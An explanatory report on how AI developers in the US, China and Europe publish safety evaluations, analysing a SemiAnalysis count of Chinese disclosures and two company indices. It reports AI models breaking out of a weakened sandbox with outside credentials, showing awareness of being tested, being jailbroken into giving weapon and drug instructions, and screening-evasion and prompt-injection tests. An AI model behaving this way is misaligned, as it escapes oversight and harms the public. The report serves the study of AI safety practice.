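# Publishing AI safety evaluations: what developers disclose in different countries, and how missing reports affect international debate

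## What developers can publish about safety tests

A safety evaluation tests whether a specific AI model behaves harmfully, can be made to behave harmfully, or has capabilities that could cause serious harm. Many developers run such tests before they release a model. Some then publish documents of two hundred pages or more, some publish one sentence saying that they tested, and some publish nothing. A safety report is any public document that gives evaluation results for a named model, whatever its developer calls it, and disclosure means making a specific result public. Differences in what developers publish now come up in arguments between the United States and China over whether the two countries could slow AI development or supervise it jointly. These arguments mostly concern frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability available when they are released.

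### From training to release

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training program adjusts until the model produces useful text. Developers save copies, or snapshots, during training and test several of them. The US company Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes how staff evaluate successive snapshots, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and then settle the model's risk level based on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. The company also has to decide which safeguards to add, who gets access and in what form.

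A hosted model's weights stay on computers the developer controls, and people use the model through the developer's website or programming interface. The developer can put filters between the user and the model, monitor for misuse, and change the filters and monitoring later. It can also sell the same model at different levels of restriction. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, but Fable, the public version, has filters that block high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which is less restricted. When the newer Fable 5.2 blocks a request in either field, Anthropic serves an answer from a different Claude model instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A developer can also release a model in stages. Google offered Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber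 defenders first and left wider availability for later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model. Users can then run the model on their own machines, study it and modify it, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a brief on Chinese developers, who specialise in this form of release. The developer cannot filter how the model is used on those machines, see what people do with it or recall the copies. Companies currently use both open and restricted release. In one week of November 2026, the Chinese company Baidu published the weights of a new model while OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, restricted its GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

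The form of release affects which test results matter. SecureBio, an independent group that tests AI models for biological risks, examined several variants of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, all built on the same underlying model, for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One of its tests asks for help in getting dangerous DNA sequences past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on their orders. Variants with OpenAI's full safeguards refused every request, while an early variant with the external filters switched off refused only 2.1%. GPT-6.2 Astra is a hosted model, so ordinary users get it with the filters on. If OpenAI had published the weights of the early variant, users could have downloaded a model that almost never refused, and reporting only the results with full safeguards would have misrepresented it.

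### What the tests measure

A content-safety evaluation tests whether a model produces forbidden or harmful text and whether it refuses the requests it should. The tester sends a batch of requests and grades the answers. OpenAI mentions requests for help with fraud or with planning a violent attack in its short safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. A second batch usually consists of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get full marks. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused the harmless questions, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Anthropic's tests follow its own usage policy, and a government could choose to forbid quite different content.

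Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could materially help someone with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons, or whether it could escape human control. The Virology Capabilities Test, a widely used example, is a set of questions, some with images, about problems in laboratory work with viruses. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the version that Anthropic ran, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts.

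Refusing a harmful request counts as a pass in a content-safety evaluation, but it spoils the measurement in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a model that refuses may still be able to answer. Anthropic therefore took several of its biology scores from the helpful-only version, and SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores. Avoiding refusals is part of elicitation, the wider effort to bring out everything a model can do through prompts, tools and further training. Poor elicitation lowers the score and makes the model look less capable than it is.

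Tests of deception and loss of control examine what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Help Net Security reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the output of Mythos 5.2 and its public twin than in that of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists similar tests, including one with a broken search tool, classed under deceptive interactions with users, and one with a honeypot,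 a planted opportunity to misbehave.

None of these can replace another. A company could publish fifty pages of excellent content-safety results without telling readers whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

### Model cards, system cards and other documents

The usual forms of safety report developed from a proposal about fairness. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a paper for a January 2019 conference, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) suggested that developers attach a one- or two-page record to every model they release. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had found that commercial face-recognition systems did not detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. These errors had come to light only after companies put the systems to use,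 and model cards were meant to give users such information from the start. A card has nine sections, including basic details, intended use, evaluation data, ethical considerations and caveats, and it breaks down test results by groups such as age, sex and skin type.

The two sample cards in the paper cover a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. Weapons and deception were not relevant to either model. Mitchell and colleagues also wrote that the section on a model's details should not oblige anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques. Model cards became common, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 of them.

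The system cards of 2026 share little with those two pages except the name. The table of contents of the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to page 210. It covers seven areas:

- catastrophic risks under the company's own policy
- cybersecurity
- responses to harmful requests
- the safety of agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools
- alignment, which is roughly whether the model behaves as its developer intends
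- the model's own welfare
- general capabilities

About forty of those pages report performance in areas such as coding and professional work, so a card's length is a poor guide to how much safety testing it contains. Not every model gets its own card. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

In principle, a system card describes the whole product, including its filters, while a model card describes only the model. Developers do not keep to this distinction. Anthropic wrote "model card" on one page of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, and then corrected it to "system card", according to the document's change log. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) sensibly treat the two names as synonyms in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

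A technical report explains how developers built a model and how well it performs, much as a research paper would, but a section on safety is optional. A company can publish a detailed system card while disclosing little about how it built the model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release of Claude Mythos 5, mentions a lengthy system card but lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. A developer can also explain its training methods in detail and include no safety evaluation.

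A safety framework is a company's general policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a given threshold. In Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the CB-1 threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold, CB-2, concerns models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds. A framework contains no test results for specific models, so publishing one is not disclosure in the sense used here.

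Risk reports combine the results and the policy. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, but its risk reports appear on a separate schedule and cover all of its models at once. The August 2026 report describes the company's models and actions as of July 15. In each new system card, Anthropic explains whether the new model changes that overall assessment. This term, too, is used loosely, since Anthropic also published a "Sabotage Risk Report" for Claude Opus 4.6 alone.

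### A scale of disclosure

Documents with the same name can contain very different amounts of information. Suppose a company releases a fictional model, Heron, and people worry it might help someone make a biological weapon. The company could publish any of the following.

| Level of disclosure | What the public sees |
|---|---|
| Nothing | An announcement with prices and coding scores. |
| "We tested it" | "Heron went through rigorous safety testing before launch." |
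| A score | "Heron scored 46% on a virology test." |
| A score with its method | The score, plus: "The test has 200 questions, and an answer must include every correct option. We switched the filters off, allowed web search and averaged ten runs. Professional virologists scored 30%." |
| A score with method, limits and the release decision | All of that, plus: "The questions test knowledge and not skill at the bench. Because Heron beat the virologists, we offer it only as a hosted model with a biology filter." |
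| The same, checked by an outsider | All of that, plus a report from an independent laboratory that had access to Heron, ran the test itself and measured 44%. |

The sentence about rigorous testing names no test and gives no number, so readers can't compare or dispute it. Publishing the score is a first step, but a score alone is only a little better. Heron's 46% would be alarming if virologists score 30% and unremarkable if they score 90%, and it would mean little if Heron had refused half the questions. Reed and colleagues make the same point about real biology scores reported without a human comparison.

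A test's limitations can change what its result means. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design DNA fragments that slip past commercial screening and still assemble into a working virus, and the model met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic adds that the automatic grading may reject designs that would work and pass others that would not, which makes the low score less reassuring. It intends to drop the test from future cards. Publishing the release decision also lets readers dispute the company's judgement. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, but kept the tighter restrictions on biology research that it had placed on Mythos 5. Readers who think those restrictions too strict, or the conclusion too lenient, can find the reasons and the evidence in one place.

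SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows what an outside check can add. The group received access on October 26, 2026, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. In between, it told OpenAI about the variant that refused only 2.1% of the screening-evasion requests, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them with the filters still off. SecureBio published its account on December 2. The check covered only biology and depended on OpenAI's willingness to share unreleased variants, although SecureBio kept control of its methods. A developer that names its outside testers without publishing their findings is still only saying that the model was tested.

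The scale applies to individual results, not to companies or whole documents, because the same system card can include the full method for a virology test and only the score for another test.

Testing, disclosure and safety are separate matters, and any of them can occur without the others. Heron's developer might run every test in the table and publish none of them. Reed and colleagues note that several real developers already share details of their evaluations with chosen outside bodies, such as government AI institutes. The public need not see those details. Developers may also disclose bad results. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's determination that both models in that release reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Good results do not prove that a model is safe. In September 2026, OpenAI added a note to its GPT-6 Astra card that the absence of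 observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A small model that only sorts email into folders may be safe even though nobody has tested it or published anything about it.

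## How many Chinese model releases come with safety results

On October 8, 2026, the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis published *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, which includes a count of how often Chinese developers disclose safety results. SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases by nine leading companies and found published safety results for 31 (3.6%). Only nine (1.1%) had a result by the time of launch. Reuters reported the figures, and news sites in several languages carried them. Both percentages depend heavily on what SemiAnalysis counted as a release and as a result.

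### How SemiAnalysis counted

Of the nine companies, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are large internet firms, while DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun are younger and specialise in AI. The review covers models they released from 2021 to September 15, 2026. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic news report, divides the total into 741 models meant for products and 116 research models. For each model, SemiAnalysis recorded the release date, the licence, and whether anyone could download the weights. Staff then searched the model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results.

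SemiAnalysis counted a release as disclosed if these documents gave a figure or a substantive finding about that particular model. The finding had to cover harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. The Indian Express, which carried the Reuters story, also lists toxicity. SemiAnalysis did not accept general statements that a company had evaluated a model or trained it to be safe. It also did not apply a flagship model's results to the smaller sizes and other versions released under the same name.

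DeepSeek, for example, makes such a general statement in a public document on how its models work. According to Arab48, the company writes that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks and is developing internal systems for managing risk. It also admits that it can't fully prevent its models from producing false information.

The definition is otherwise lenient. A single toxicity score is enough, even if the developer explains neither the method nor the limitations, and it counts the same as a two-hundred-page system card. The 31 releases therefore have at least one safety result on record, but the number with documentation that a specialist would call adequate may be lower.

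Organisations other than the developer can also publish safety results. In July 2025 CAICT, a state-affiliated Chinese research institute, released safety evaluations of 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen series and four from the GLM series of Zhipu, now called Z.ai. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable risk". But CAICT has anonymised most of its published results for Chinese models, so readers often can't match a finding to a model. Even a named result would show more about CAICT's openness than the developer's. SemiAnalysis, by contrast, searched the kinds of documents that developers write themselves.

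Safety assessments that developers file with regulators do not count as publication either. Chinese companies must file one of more than a hundred pages to get a model onto the internet regulator's register, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*.

### What the 31 releases disclosed, and when

SemiAnalysis sorted the 857 releases into four groups. The table also splits the 31 disclosed releases by date.

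| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A specific safety result for the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| – published at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| – published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| – timing not reported | 6 | 0.7% |
| Safety claims without figures | 10 | 1.2% |
| Only press or investor accounts | 3 | 0.4% |
| Nothing | 813 | 94.9% |

The split by date comes from Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*. He counts nine releases with results at launch and 16 with results afterwards, which leaves six of the 31 unaccounted for. Even if all six had come with results on launch day, the launch-day total would be only 15 releases, or 1.8%.

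In the 16 cases where safety results came late, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. A six-week delay matters most for an open-weight model, because many copies may be out of the developer's reach by then, and a late result can explain a problem but do little to contain it.

The nine launch documents also covered rather little. According to Antipov, only four dealt with behavioural safety, which is roughly what content-safety evaluations cover. Three included tests of a model's capabilities for cyberattacks or biological harm. That is about 0.35% of the 857 releases, arguably the more relevant figure for anyone concerned about catastrophic misuse.

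Chinese developers seem to publish safety results slightly more often for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, than for other models. Antipov reports that 93% of reasoning model releases have no published results and calls this the most noticeable gap. SemiAnalysis found nothing for 94.9% of all 857 releases, and 96.4% lack a result if one adds the 13 with only claims or second-hand accounts. Antipov also notes that reasoning models are improving faster than other kinds, which is a better reason to worry about them than the share without results.

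SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Some had published results in one area or another, as the three launch documents show.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the problem of late results

Some releases are hard to classify in a yes-or-no count. DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it internationally known, with open weights in January 2025. Safety results appeared in September, when the journal *Nature* published a paper on the model. By SemiAnalysis's definition, R1 counts as disclosed because the results are specific and belong to a named model, but not as disclosed at launch.

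For about eight months, people downloaded DeepSeek's R1, built products on it and argued about its risks without the developer's own safety figures. The results DeepSeek later published still seem worth having, partly because they are unflattering. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, a commentary from the China Media Project, cites a statistic from DeepSeek's technical papers that its model was up to three times as easy to jailbreak as comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek responded that a "risk control system" deals with the problem.

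DeepSeek's risk controls cover its own website but not downloaded copies of R1. Staff at the China Media Project report that they needed about five minutes to get R1 to give accurate instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives. They also tried DeepSeek's website, where the risk controls were presumably running, and call the results "hardly encouraging". This was an informal test by critics of Chinese AI policy, who published no success rate, so it can't confirm or refute DeepSeek's figures. It does show why the figures were useful, since DeepSeek had made a claim about a named model and a named safeguard that outsiders could test.

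Publishing R1's jailbreak results raises DeepSeek's score in SemiAnalysis's count, even though the results were poor. A company that publishes alarming results scores higher than one that withholds reassuring ones, as it should in a measure of disclosure.

DeepSeek does not seem to publish safety results regularly. According to *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company did no documented safety testing before it released the weights of V3.2, a later model. Documented testing of one model doesn't tell us much about what a company does with the next, which is a reason to count releases individually.

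### GLM-5.3 and the problem of partial results

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, claiming it rivalled Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber defence, but held back the weights, citing safety. In ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said that as far as they knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying a weight release before. The researcher took it as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights.

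Antipov writes that, of the launch documents in the review, the one for GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper evaluation of cyber and biological capabilities. It is an awkward case because a cybersecurity result may be both a safety result and an advertisement. A model that is good at finding holes in software is useful to both defenders and attackers, and a developer may report the same score under "performance" or "risks". SemiAnalysis's definition covers findings on dangerous capabilities, so a specific cyber result can qualify. A reader would still want to know whether Z.ai had tried to find the most harm the model could do without its refusals, or had only run a benchmark that customers care about.

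Z.ai also publicly described its safeguards against the risk. ChinaTechNews lists systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training remains in effect when others run the released weights, and users can try to undo it with further training. Delaying the release of the weights therefore kept the model, for a while, in the only setting where all the protections worked.

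A staged release like this one also makes it less clear what "at launch" means. SemiAnalysis dated releases by their first public appearance. If a developer offers a hosted model in August, publishes test results in September and releases the weights in October, that method counts the results as a month late, even though they came out a month before anyone could download the model. Either date can reasonably count as the launch, but the developer can't undo the release of the weights.

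Z.ai has published more than most companies, but its disclosure for GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was still patchy. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed the model, it noted that Z.ai had not reported any agent security results of its own. Agent security tests measure, for instance, whether hidden instructions in an email or calendar entry can trick a model into working for an attacker. A release can therefore count as having safety results because its developer published one kind of test, even if the developer published nothing on another.

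### One model or twenty?

The most serious problem with the 3.6% figure is its denominator. AI companies usually release a family of models, with a large flagship, several smaller sizes and perhaps versions for programming or images, and each of these can count as a release.

A company's disclosure rate depends on whether we count individual releases or model families. Suppose a company releases a flagship and 19 variants, and publishes a careful safety report only on the flagship. It has disclosed results for 5% of its releases but 100% of its model families. A rival that releases only a flagship, with an identical report, scores 100% on both measures. The first company could raise its rate by release to 100% by cancelling the variants, without publishing any more safety results.

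How much this might change the real figures depends on the average family size. If the average family had *n* members, the 857 releases would form 857/*n* families. In the best case, the 31 releases with disclosed results would all belong to different families. The share of families with at least one result would then be at most *n* × 3.6%, and the share with a result at launch at most *n* × 1.1%. The family sizes below are assumptions, chosen only to show the range.

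| Average releases per family | Families | Most that could have any result | Most that could have a result at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 857 | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 171 | 18% | 5% |
| 10 | 86 | 36% | 11% |
| 20 | 43 | 72% | 21% |

These shares are upper limits, and the true ones are lower whenever two of the disclosed releases belong to the same family. With 20 releases per family, it could be true both that almost no Chinese releases have safety results and that most Chinese model families do. The conclusion that most families launch without results is more robust, since even in the bottom row about four in five would have had no published result when their first users arrived.

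SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship model's results to its variants because they can behave very differently, as SecureBio found with GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone installing a small Qwen model needs to know about that model, and a report on the largest model in the family is an imperfect substitute. But counting by release gives a tiny model the same weight as a flagship. The tiny model may be too weak to help anyone with a pathogen, and a developer could reasonably skip the expensive tests for it.

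The count by release helps a user estimate whether a randomly chosen Chinese model comes with safety data, but it is much less suitable for judging how diligent a company is. SemiAnalysis warned readers against using its company percentages as a safety ranking. As Arab48 explains, companies differ in how they name and divide their versions and sizes. A start-up with a few models and an internet giant with hundreds could therefore get very different percentages even if their reporting habits were similar, which also weakens comparisons between start-ups and large firms.

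Other choices affect the overall share less. Leaving out the 116 research models would raise it to 4.2% at most, even if all 31 releases with safety results were products. SemiAnalysis acknowledges that its findings apply only to the material it examined, but the share would reach 5% only if it had missed 12 releases with safety results, and 10% only if it had missed 55.

The long period is a bigger problem. The 3.6% is an average over almost six years, and a model from 2021 counts as much as one from August 2026, so the figure doesn't show whether practice has been getting better or worse. If, for example, 600 of the releases dated from before 2025 and none of those had any results, the share since then would be 31 out of 257, or 12%, and a reader of the headline figure would miss a considerable improvement.

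The finding on frontier text models avoids most of these difficulties. If no such model has public results in all three areas of dangerous capability, the answer is zero in every year, whether one counts releases or families. People could dispute which models are frontier models or which developers are major, but splitting a family into more variants can't change the result. For an argument about severe risks, this finding is better evidence than the 3.6% figure.

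### Private tests and American models

SemiAnalysis checked only whether developers had published safety results, so companies may have tested any of the 813 models for which it found none. Baptista's Reuters report, *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, states this limitation near the top. Antipov's article also explains that a lack of published results does not mean developers skipped internal checks, but its headline says China has thrown out its safety rules to beat Silicon Valley.

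The review also gives no comparable figure for American companies. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for "some major frontier-model launches", but this describes their best-known products. It can't be compared with a percentage of everything that nine Chinese companies have released since 2021, including small variants and research models. Unless each American variant had its own results, counting every American release by the same rules would also produce a lower figure than the record for flagships suggests, though the Chinese figures can't show how much lower.

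### Releases since the cut-off

SemiAnalysis's figures don't cover the models Chinese companies have released since September 15, 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was out by October 23, when Willison (2026), a programmer who tries out new models on his blog, tested it with a drawing prompt. Baidu released the weights of a new model in November. We can't tell from either event what safety results, if any, came with the model. The same caution applies to anything Alibaba or Tencent has released since the cut-off.

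The LessWrong post that criticised the release of V3.2 also objected that no leading Chinese company had published a safety policy. That objection is now out of date, because DeepSeek published a policy on its website on December 3, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The policy would not add to DeepSeek's total under SemiAnalysis's rules, which don't count safety frameworks.

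## How companies in different countries compare

SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese releases, so we can't tell from its 3.6% figure whether Chinese companies are unusual. The evidence on other countries consists of individual cases in which Western companies published late, little or nothing, and three indices that score companies or products from different countries. This evidence suggests that a few American companies publish far more than anyone else, while most of the industry in the United States, China and Europe publishes little. National differences are clearest for dangerous-capability evaluations, but the divide is between American companies and all others, including the leading French developer as well as the Chinese companies.

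### Missing, late and thin reports

A safety report is missing if the developer has published no safety results for the model. It is late if the results appear after the public can use the model. It is thin if it leaves out a major risk, or the details readers need to interpret the results. For a released model, a missing report becomes a late one when the developer publishes it, and it may also be thin.

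All three have happened at large American companies.

| Product | Released | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 days |
| Meta's Llama 4 | April 5, 2025 | With the release, but thin | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | None of its own | – |

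Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had still not published a safety report two weeks after launching Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it presented as its most capable model so far. A Google DeepMind spokesperson had told them on April 2 that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google also called the release experimental and said it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. It did not answer their question about whether British or American government testers had examined the model, although it had given earlier Gemini models to the British testers.

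The card came out a week after their article, but the dispute continued. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, whatever the developer calls the release. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The same disagreement about what "launch" means makes GLM-5.3 hard to date. The parliamentarians seem to have had the better argument, because a user faces the same risks from an experimental model as from a finished one.

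OpenAI also released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, in stages. Subscribers to the most expensive plan got it on February 2. OpenAI published the system card on the day it opened the tool to its other paying subscribers, so the card was on time if the wider release counts as the launch. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had done its safety testing before the first release.

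xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took longest. Its 42 days for Grok 4 happen to equal the median delay that SemiAnalysis found among late Chinese results. Dan Hendrycks, an outside safety adviser to xAI, said soon after the launch that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but for six weeks the public had only his word for it. xAI did better with the next version, Grok 4.1, and published a model card on release day in November 2025.

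Meta published a model card for Llama 4 when it released the model. Nolan and Kahn report criticism of the card's length and lack of detail, and quote no reply from Meta. The card covers many subjects, including energy use, safeguards and what Meta calls critical risks, but it describes Meta's tests on weapons and cyberattacks without giving scores. On the disclosure scale for Heron, that part of the card is barely above "we tested it". The missing scores matter more because Llama 4 was an open-weight model.

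OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day as GPT-5.4 Thinking but published a system card that covers only Thinking. Pro costs much more than Thinking and works much longer on each task. Critics thought Pro was probably the best system in the world for some kinds of biological research, and wrote that OpenAI had released it without any public safety evaluations. They did not think it posed a catastrophic risk, mostly because OpenAI's filters also apply to Pro. GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, also had no system card of its own.

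The critics later added a correction to their post. The practice went back at least to an earlier model, o3-pro, and other people had already complained about it. GPT-5 Pro was also probably not a separate model, as it seems to run the Thinking model several times on the same problem and combine or select from the results. For o3-pro, OpenAI had referred readers to the system card for o3, saying the underlying model was the same. For GPT-5, it called the Thinking results "strong proxies" for Pro's and did not repeat most of the tests.

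OpenAI's own GPT-5 system card shows a weakness in the company's reasoning. OpenAI ran its biological tests separately on GPT-5's Pro version because extra computation can raise scores and the model was already close to a risk threshold. Scores for GPT-5.4 Thinking could therefore understate what GPT-5.4 Pro can do. The critics still recommended that outsiders test such systems quickly after release.

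Under SemiAnalysis's rules, GPT-5.4 Pro would probably count as a release without results. American companies, in other words, also leave variants undocumented.

### Flagship models in June 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares one flagship model from each of nine developers, which avoids the problem of variants. The institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents up to June 3, 2026, and also surveyed the companies. The table below lists the areas in which it found dangerous-capability or related evaluations, and the outside testers it could name. "AI research" means tests of whether a model could speed up or automate the development of more powerful AI.

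| Developer and flagship | Risk areas with evaluations | Outside testers named |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US), Claude Opus 4.7 | Biology and chemistry, cyber, AI research, misalignment, manipulation | UK AI Security Institute |
| OpenAI (US), GPT-5.5 | Biology and chemistry, cyber, AI research, misalignment | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AI Security Institute |
| Google DeepMind (US-owned), Gemini 3.1 Pro | Biology and chemistry, cyber, AI research, misalignment, manipulation | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
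| Meta (US), Muse Spark | Biology and chemistry, cyber, AI research, misalignment | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Scale AI and others |
| xAI (US), Grok 4.1 | Biology and chemistry, cyber, deception and manipulation | None |
| DeepSeek (China), V4 | None | None |
| Z.ai (China), GLM-5 | None | None |
| Alibaba Cloud (China), Qwen 3.5 Max | None | None |
| Mistral (France), Mistral Large 3 | None | None |

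Every American flagship has results in at least three areas, and none of the others has any. This is the strongest evidence that disclosure differs by country, and it fits SemiAnalysis's finding on Chinese frontier text models. But Mistral has no results listed either, just like DeepSeek, which weakens the case that the missing results are due to something particular to China.

The rows marked "None" concern severe risks, so those companies may still have published content-safety results, such as refusal rates. Z.ai published a cybersecurity score for GLM-5, 43.2% on a public test of finding weaknesses in real software. The Future of Life Institute did not count it because Z.ai reported it as a measure of performance, without assessing risk.

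The table also doesn't show which reports were on time, because the Future of Life Institute recorded what the documents contained by June but not how long after each launch they appeared. Several developers have since released newer flagship models, and Z.ai's launch document for GLM-5.3 was fuller, so the gap may already be a little narrower.

Some omissions are common to all nine companies, from those with the longest reports to those with no report. None had hired outsiders to check the accuracy and quality of its own dangerous-capability evaluations, which is different from hiring them to run additional tests. None had run a human uplift trial on the listed flagship, a controlled experiment that compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model.

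### Rankings by company

The same index grades each company in six areas, from risk assessment to corporate governance. Seven specialists from universities and non-profit groups read the evidence and give letter grades, which the institute averages on a scale where 4.0 is an A. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford, instead scored 13 companies on 100 specific questions, with one point for each satisfactory disclosure.

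The next table compares the two for the nine companies in the first index. The risk-assessment column starts with the grades from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Overall safety score, July 2026 | Risk-assessment grade, December 2025 and July 2026 | Position in Stanford's index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B, then C+ | Middle |
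| OpenAI | 2.28 | B, then C+ | Middle |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+, then C+ | Middle (as Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 | D, then D+ | Middle |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D+, then F | Not scored |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D, then F | Middle |
| xAI | 0.65 | D, then D- | Bottom |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D, then F | Middle |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Not scored, then F | Bottom |

The five American companies average 1.78 overall and the three Chinese companies 0.74, though xAI scores below both Z.ai and Alibaba. American companies take the top four places, which suggests that region has some connection with the result, even if it doesn't cause it. The Future of Life Institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem and not a regional one, since one American, one Chinese and one European company received failing grades. This is weak support for the claim, because the failures amount to one in five American companies,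 one in three Chinese companies and the only European company in the index.

Every American company now ranks above every non-American company on risk assessment, the grade most closely related to disclosure. Six months earlier, Z.ai's D+ was better than the grades of Meta and xAI. This part of the index covers each company's current flagship model, so a grade can fall when a new model without documentation replaces an older one that had some. Z.ai's fall to an F therefore may not mean that it became more secretive. Several leading companies' grades fell too. The panel also gained a member, and its reviewers may weight the indicators as they like, so small changes between editions are not very informative.

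The overall score covers more than disclosure, and only some of its 37 indicators concern test results. Under information sharing, companies get credit for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which is a political position, and for answering the institute's own survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer. The survey credit does not appear to bias the score against Chinese companies, since Z.ai did answer and finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba. The report's table lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C, but its text lists it as a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gives the C.

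Wan and colleagues found that American companies score only slightly higher than others in Stanford's index, mostly because they disclose more about what happens after release, such as their usage policies. The average score is about 41 out of 100. IBM leads with 95, followed by the American company Writer and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, and the three average 78. Alibaba and DeepSeek are in a middle group, averaging 36, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon. Mistral is in the bottom group with the American companies xAI and Midjourney, an image-generation company, which both score 14.

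The two indices differ because they cover different subjects. Stanford's 100 questions include training data sources, the energy used in training, model architecture and the number of users. Ten questions concern risks and the measures against them, and only one asks whether the developer tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. A company that releases its weights and explains its architecture earns points even if it discloses no safety results. Alibaba and DeepSeek's position near OpenAI is therefore good evidence that Chinese companies are not unusually secretive in general, but it says little about their safety reports.

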